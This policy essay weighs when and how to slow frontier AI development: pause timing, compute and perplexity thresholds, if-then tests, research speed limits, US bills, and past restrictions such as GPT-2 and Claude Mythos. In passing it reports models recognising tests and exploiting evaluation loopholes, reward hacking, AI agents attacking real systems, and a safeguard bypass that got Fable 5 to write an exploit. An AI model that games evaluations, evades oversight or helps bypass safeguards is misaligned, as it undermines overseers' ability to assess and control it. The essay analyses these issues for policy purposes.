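Most of the important inputs are judgements. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures "for the sake of example". The group also guessed that a well-run risk cap would lower the danger from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that guess as the effect of a year-long pause and calculates from it that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured that effect, and the split of the danger between operating models and improving them is also an assumption.

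The arithmetic is more useful than the percentages because it shows which facts a government would need before it could promise both safety and speed. If the starting risk were lower, the two promises would be no easier to keep, because Gan lowers the cap in proportion, but the same loss of services would be harder to justify.

### Early pauses and late ones

Gan also compares year-long pauses that begin at different times. Each pause moves computing power from development to safety, and development then continues along its old path. The table shows the best month to begin and the remaining chance of catastrophe under different assumptions about how much more productive safety research is by the end of the 18 months and how much of the knowledge gained at the start still helps with the final models.

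| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting until the ideal date is only three percentage points better than starting at once. Whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones matters much more. If half of them don't, the remaining risk roughly doubles.

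Bostrom favours a later pause partly because he models the launch as a single event. A system that developers have built but not deployed is ideal to study and adds no danger, except in one version of the model where people also become more likely to die of other causes during the wait. In Gan's model, the strongest system is already dangerous while researchers study it. About three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so a pause that begins near the end prolongs people's exposure to a very dangerous system.

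The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The attack does not show how quickly the danger grows as models improve. If developers could reliably contain a system while they studied it, Bostrom's late pause would look much better.

### Waiting for the right moment

A government that wanted to pause at the best moment would have to recognise it. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed covers the upper half of the range of ability in its last three months, so a committee that met once a quarter could miss most of it. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that by the time people agree AI has reached the project's Automated Coder milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

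A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the government's hazard cap. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's main scenario exceeds the cap from month 13 onwards. In the version where research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge goes out of date, no year-long pause can keep the hazard within the cap, whenever it begins. If the cap were about three times higher, the pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would leave the final models too dangerous, and a later one would begin after the hazard had already exceeded the cap. A real government would have to act within this window of about ten weeks without knowing when it had started.

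Political pressure could also make a late pause harder. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that AI able to do most jobs will be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists will fight any halt. AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up other AI research even more, because progress in ability is easier to measure. Dickens also doubts that a leading developer would give up its lead at the last minute. It would have to accept a sure loss to avoid an uncertain disaster, and would be under great pressure to convince itself that it could continue safely.

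Dickens gives one good reason why a late pause might be easier. By then, AI may have taken many people's jobs and made voters angry enough to demand one. It is hard to say which pressure would be stronger. But relying on public anger would be risky, because job losses could come well after the most dangerous research.

Bostrom describes the opposite failure, in which people postpone the launch each time its date arrives. Both failures can happen because the person deciding always has a reason to put off the painful choice. A rule agreed in advance and tied to dates or test results would help prevent either.

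### What each view would have advised

In 2023, Amodei would have advised continuing development. Bostrom's later model also supports continuing, since there was no superintelligence to study and a pause would have come long before the period of fastest safety research. Dickens's reasoning would have supported stopping then, while companies had less money at stake. Gan's model begins at the Automated Coder, so it applies to 2023 only indirectly, through how long safety knowledge lasts. If Amodei is right about how little researchers could have learned from the models of 2023, a pause then would have given little protection against those of 2026.

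A pause in 2023 would have postponed the models of 2026, giving legislators and people responsible for computer security more time to prepare. They might not have used that time well while the risks were still so unclear, so the case against a long pause in 2023 is fairly strong. But there was little reason not to practise for one. Without delaying any models, companies could have agreed then on how to measure their use of computing power and what access to give outside evaluators.

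By late 2026, advice on when to slow down had become more similar. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down immediately. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about aggressive pacing but all supported starting a moderate version. In Gan's scenario, starting early is better in most cases, provided that safety research works. Bostrom would still have advised moving quickly until a superintelligence was technically possible and being ready to stop briefly at that point. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

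Supporters of slowing down did not all mean the same thing by it. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes much further. He thinks nobody at a leading company should now be working to make models more capable, even if rivals continue, and argues that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. In August, Mowshowitz was not yet convinced by Irving, but he was much less sure of his own view than two weeks earlier. In a letter calling for a pause, Senator Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies had promised to pause if the danger became too great.

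The arguments about timing support a moderate slowdown in late 2026 better than an immediate halt. A slowdown that came somewhat too early would delay some benefits and use up part of the lead over rivals, but governments and evaluators would learn how to run a stricter one. If it came too late, the most dangerous period might be over before anyone had built the means to slow development.

Justifying a halt would require better evidence that the extra time would make later models safer, and companies could start collecting that evidence now. They could apply the alignment methods that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next generation and publish how often the methods failed. If the methods kept working, that would be a good reason to do more of the research early. If they soon stopped working, a government would have more reason to save part of its permitted delay for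 later.

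## Rules that bind future models and leave present ones alone

Any slowdown, early or late, needs a rule defining which models it covers. The fifth premise assumes that legislators can write such a rule for models nobody has built yet without also covering the ones people already use. The rule needs a trigger that tracks danger closely enough to separate the two groups and that developers can measure before the harm could happen.

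### Training compute

For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and predicts. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10^25 operations.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the US government on their training runs and safety tests for models above 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold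 in SB 53. The model in the example would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones, and neither law bans a model for its size alone.

As training methods improve, the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year. Developers can also make a model more capable after training. Bengio and colleagues report large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. A count of training operations doesn't include that additional computing power.

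An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a fixed line. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations of training today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. Suppose also that letting a model compute at length before it answers is worth a tenfold increase in training. After t years, the training needed is

4 × 10^26 / (3^t × s)

where s is 1 for a model that answers quickly and 10 for one that computes at length. Meanwhile, the compute that goes into an ordinary office assistant starts at 2 × 10^25 and triples each year as chips get cheaper.

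| Training compute | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model that answers quickly | 4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Dangerous model that computes at length | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Office assistant | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

A law with a threshold of 10^26 training operations at first covers the dangerous model that answers quickly and exempts the office assistant. Two years later, it covers the office assistant but not that dangerous model. It never covers the dangerous model that computes at length. Regulators can't fix this by moving the threshold, because they would have to lower it to cover the dangerous models and raise it to exempt the office assistant.

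This failure matters more for some risks than for others. If the dangerous model answers quickly, the first company to build one still has to exceed the law's threshold, and the law misses only those who reach the same ability later and more cheaply. That may be enough if the main worry is losing control of the first system able to overpower people, but it does little to stop a cult that wants help with a pathogen and is willing to wait two years.

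Compute works better as a way of choosing which models to test. A company that trains a very large model can afford testing, and what happens next can then depend on the results. Amodei's June 2026 proposal for compulsory outside testing combined compute and testing in this way.

### California's two attempts

California nearly imposed much stricter rules at the same threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Few if any models had reached that size, so the bill would have applied almost entirely to future ones. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as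 mass deaths from a weapon the model had helped to make, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In his veto message, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. It would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

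Newsom was right about small models, as the table suggests, but that is a reason to widen the law or improve its trigger rather than to have no law. The objection about use is the rival view from earlier in the debate, that rules should follow the harm a system does in a particular job. This makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, but it misses loss of control, which could begin on the developer's own computers before anybody had given the model a job.

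After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on risky releases and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Its remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Newsom thus accepted the threshold he had criticised once the consequences of crossing it were mild. This is defensible, because if SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a similar mistake under SB 1047 might have kept a useful model off the market.

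SB 53 also has a partial remedy for thresholds that go out of date. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, though the legislature would still have to pass them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing it to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

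### Tests and if-then commitments

A trigger based on tests measures a model's abilities directly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the usual form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer names an ability and promises a safeguard if a model turns out to have it. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep customers from easily getting that help. If the safeguard was not ready, the developer would delay release or, in the worst case, stop development.

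People who disagree about the future can still agree on commitments like this. Somebody who thinks AI will never be able to help a novice build a weapon gives up nothing by promising a safeguard for that case. A model that lacks the ability only has to be tested. Large developers have widely adopted the idea, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Most of the frameworks are voluntary.

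The "if" condition can fail when a test misses a dangerous ability. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues add that models exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Evaluators may also not try hard enough to elicit an ability, or may test the model without the tools that a determined user would give it.

Tests can also become too easy. Companies defend a release partly by showing an upper limit on the risk, for instance by showing that the model fails a task easier than the dangerous one. This stops working once the model passes every such task, because passing an easier task does not show whether it could do the dangerous one. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that developers are closer to this situation than most people realise. It suggests testing models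 on problems that nobody has solved yet. That would keep the tests difficult, but a model's success in mathematics is weak evidence of whether it could run a laboratory or evade its overseers.

Companies may eventually have no test hard enough to show whether a model is dangerous. If a rule requires a safeguard only after a test has proved the danger, a company could then release a model that might be dangerous without it. Requiring the safeguard unless a test has ruled the danger out would prevent this, but it would stop more harmless models, and nearly all of them once the tests were inadequate. The seemingly technical wording of an if-then rule therefore settles much of the dispute over the burden of proof.

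Safeguards also take time to build. If an ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year, the company has to start building it when models reach an eighth of the dangerous level. A commitment triggered only at the dangerous level would require a year's halt. Safeguards against misuse exist in some form, such as filters and stronger security for the weights. But nobody yet knows what safeguard would be enough for a system that could overpower people, so an if-then commitment about loss of control could turn into a pause of unknown length.

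### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that does not depend on knowing which abilities to test for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should compare their models by how well they make these predictions. This is measured by perplexity, or equivalently by the loss described earlier. Lower values mean better predictions.

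In the central passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today. Developers would therefore commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. More limits would follow the first. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each one.

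Compute thresholds don't account for better training methods, which improve a model's predictions without using more compute. Perplexity does, because it falls as predictions improve. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

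A limit on loss per token would affect companies differently depending on how they divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. The loss per token is then 0.77 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit per token. The solution is to use the same text for everyone and divide the total loss by something that doesn't vary between companies, such as the number of characters. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard.

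A bigger problem is that perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, stresses this point about loss and writes that a complete system of pacing would need to offset the drawbacks of basing a limit on it. The omission can matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would not have distinguished between the two models.

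Such a limit might also push developers towards the part of training that is more likely to teach models bad habits. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. OpenAI found one of these problems in the training run where rewards reinforced a model's habit of searching for hidden files.

Companies could also game the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and since the loss for each piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. That trick would be easy to notice, but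 subtler ones may exist, so auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may also be unclear whether a company has cheated. For example, it might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its perplexity figures hard to compare with other companies' figures.

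Larsen and colleagues also worry about what they call overhang. Under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better methods that their companies could not yet use. If the limit ended, a company broke it, or somebody stole the methods, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. They also think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

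Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would gain time, and that a flawed standard would be easier to improve than no standard. Kaplan also wants to work on shared measures and has published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Perplexity is a useful early warning because it can show unexpected progress before anyone has designed a test for the results. But it would be a poor choice as the only condition for a binding limit, because companies could comply and still build far more capable models.

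### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another kind of rule ignores how capable a model is and limits what its developer may do with it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- They must submit to testing and audits.
- Independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
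- A speed limit must prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.
- The law must govern the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is the most unusual proposal. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or release. But he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

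An advantage of a waiting period over any fixed threshold is that it becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to revise it. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 75-day wait takes up about 40% of the time between models. If AI research accelerates until a new model is ready every two months, each model's successor will be finished before the model itself is allowed to help with research.

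Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

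Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likened Amodei's call for a slowdown to braking to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a decisive level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait.

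Häggström's criticism is fair if the 14-day wait is meant to prevent disaster. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step. It gives the company practice in separating a new model from the company's research, which a longer rule would require. It also gives safety researchers a head start if they may use the new model straight away.

It is hard to decide which models and which uses such a rule would cover. A company that kept improving a single model in small steps might never have a "new" one. Writing better training code is clearly capabilities research, but a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer, more capable or both. Engineers could also help research indirectly by using the new model to improve office software that researchers rely on. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to see how staff used the model every day.

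Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would help, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing the full evidence may be impossible. When METR assessed research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Speeding them up is a real danger if the rule is meant to slow the whole field, which is a good argument for evaluators who can see such evidence without publishing it.

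Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers the safety standards Anthropic holds up for others "woefully inadequate". Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had lobbied for something different. A draft bill it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. The draft would arguably have made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Legislators who like the November principles would benefit from comparing them with the legal text Anthropic eventually supports.

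### A cap set low on purpose

All of these triggers are meant to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) largely abandon that aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they set it far below the frontier.

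| Training compute of a new model | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Two open-weight models from 2025 exceed that level, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Neither was the strongest model of its time. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI but stop developers from training new models on that scale, even if they were no more powerful than existing ones.

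A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations but about two weeks to reach 10^22. Someone hiding a small group of chips could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would have great trouble training a banned one.

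Better methods would weaken this cap, like any other. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the cap after about 15 months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce these restrictions. Policing research is much more intrusive than counting chips, because a better algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposal would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but that further progress could make it less effective. They also accepted that the political will did not exist.

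A low cap would ban many harmless models to be sure of stopping a fatal one, so it makes sense only to somebody who is confident in the earlier premises. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. To somebody who puts the chance at 0.1%, the same cap would seem to ban most of an industry for very little benefit.

### Three bills before Congress

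The three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 mostly rely on tests. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | What brings the rules into play | Who tests the model | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of an advanced model | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
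| MONITOR Act | A developer's plan to release an advanced model | Independent organisations | Any release it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Deployment, inside the company or outside | Government evaluators inside companies | Unacceptably dangerous releases, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |

FRONTIER began in July as a bill by two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors. That version based duties on the developer's size and aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is easy to measure, and basing duties on it spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But size is a poor guide to danger if a small company can build on a powerful open-weight model. Trahan's revised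 version no longer has a formal Republican sponsor.

MONITOR, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, even if no test has shown a danger. This rule fits the existential-risk view most closely because it puts the burden on the developer. But the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a rule that applies at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

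SAFE covers that case because its tests would come before internal use. For its limits on pace, the regulator would choose the measure, which might be compute, test scores, perplexity or some combination, and could replace it once companies had learned to evade it. But choosing the measure is the hardest question, and officials would have to do it quickly, while companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the one that hindered them least.

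None of the three can take effect soon. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, government evaluators might not have to be inside the companies until around the end of 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately once SAFE became law, but for the first 18 months would have to decide when to do so without the evaluators whose job would be to spot the danger. Outside auditors might fill part of the gap, since the White House has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December 2026.

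## How earlier warnings and restrictions turned out

Since 2019, companies, campaigners and governments have raised alarms about particular AI models, and several times they have restricted a model that had hurt nobody. Each alarm depended on a forecast, a judgement about timing and a line between dangerous and ordinary models, so the outcomes are evidence about most of the argument for restriction. They are only indirect evidence about the fear of extinction, because most of the alarms concerned misuse.

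### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water, but it wrote better than earlier models. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights and held back the full model. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

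OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how, during those nine months, the company watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted this talk, so the warning may have drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought, but it could not see what governments or organised criminals were doing.

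Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the full model. People surveyed by a Cornell University team rated the credibility of its writing at an average of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, which was already public. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model, an early use of the marginal-risk argument. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was attempting such misuse.

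A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University also got around the restriction by rebuilding GPT-2 themselves. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to researchers, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to prove that it could. Vanya Cohen, a member of the Brown group, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on detecting fake text more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory that released a model in stages, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

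The restriction on GPT-2 is easier to judge than most because it ended. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no wave of automated propaganda followed, so the alarm was false for that model. The restriction did little harm, since researchers had smaller versions to work with and waited only nine months for the largest.

### Two proposals that nobody adopted

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for at least six months. It warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and losing control of civilisation. It proposed that the laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would check, and that governments impose the pause if the laboratories refused.

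No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. Much stronger models followed over the next three years without causing a catastrophe, and both Amodei and the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo later judged the proposal premature. But the letter gave no date for the dangers it described, so the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove it wrong. The six-month pause might also have changed very little. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within those six months.

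The letter was a weak warning because it rested on a general worry about how fast models were improving, with no test showing what the next one could do. Companies that ignored it had no specific finding to rebut. Some of its requests were still sound, and in 2026 the companies themselves were proposing outside evaluators and shared limits.

The dispute over open weights did involve specific lines. A report for the US State Department by the firm Gladstone AI recommended in early 2024 that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Some proposals of the time put the line for special controls at around 10^24 operations of training. Meta's Llama 3, which came out in April 2024, had up to 70 billion weights and had learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took

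6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

which is six times that line. People have surely misused Llama 3 in ordinary ways, but it has caused no known catastrophe, and stronger models have been free to download since.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting the weights of the models then available. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government build the capacity to gather and evaluate evidence, and to act if the risks grew.

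The NTIA's advice to monitor open models rather than restrict them has held up well for the models of 2024. A ban on open models trained with more than 10^24 operations would have taken Llama 3 away from researchers and small companies, and there is no sign so far that it would have prevented a disaster. This does not show that monitoring will work for stronger models, because a government that discovers a danger after publication cannot recall the weights. Monitoring is a reasonable policy while each open model is only slightly more capable than the last, but it would fail if one release were far more capable.

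### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a company acting on a test it could not interpret with confidence. Anthropic could not rule out from its planning trial that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model with filters for a narrow range of questions about weapons and tighter security for the weights.

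Nobody is known to have built such a weapon with Opus 4. The filters may have stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded, the model may have been too weak to make a difference, or nobody capable may have tried. That summer's laboratory trial, which found no clear gain for novices using AI models, is some evidence that the filters came before they were needed. Anthropic later reported blocking work that could have led to biological weapons, which is evidence that some people would try. Neither finding establishes what would have happened without the filters. Because the model stayed on sale and most customers never asked about pathogens, the filters did not have to be very likely to make a difference to be justified.

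The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had much firmer support. Anthropic's model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. These included a chain of bugs in the core of Linux that let the model take full control of a machine. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Anthropic's fear that attackers would use the next generation of models against the software behind banks, hospitals, power and transport. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of technology and security companies, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could repair the flaws first.

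The ability that Anthropic warned about was real, and other developers were close to having it. Some people suspected the warning was a publicity stunt. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* accepts that such claims excite customers, but points out that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Within three months, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company.

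The restriction also gave companies time to repair flaws, and later attackers cannot use a repaired flaw, whichever model they have. This makes Mythos Preview the best example of a timely restriction among the seven cases. The number of attacks the restriction prevented is unknown, because some of the flaws might have stayed hidden for years and criminals might have found others.

In June Anthropic put a version with stronger safeguards on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, took this as proof that the danger had been hype and wrote that Anthropic had just "tacked some guardrails on". His criticism is weaker because Anthropic kept the unfiltered model for selected partners, so the restriction now applied to dangerous uses rather than the whole model. Whether this was safe depended on how well the filters worked, and the US government soon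 decided that they did not work well enough.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released the two versions on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that blocked most hacking tasks, while Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer filters. On 12 June, the company received an order under export-control law barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Since Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

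The letter did not explain the danger. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users would get around the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

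If those tests are right, the discovery added almost no risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government could also have had a better reason than the one that became public. A small hole in the safeguards of an exceptionally good hacking model may indicate larger ones, even if nothing dangerous has come through yet. But officials published neither that argument nor any evidence for it.

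The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them.

On the public evidence, this was a false alarm, and a more disruptive one than GPT-2. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people lost access. Congress may need years to pass a law, but the case showed that government can also act quickly, because an agency used existing powers to stop a frontier model within hours. The agency could do so only because Anthropic held the weights.

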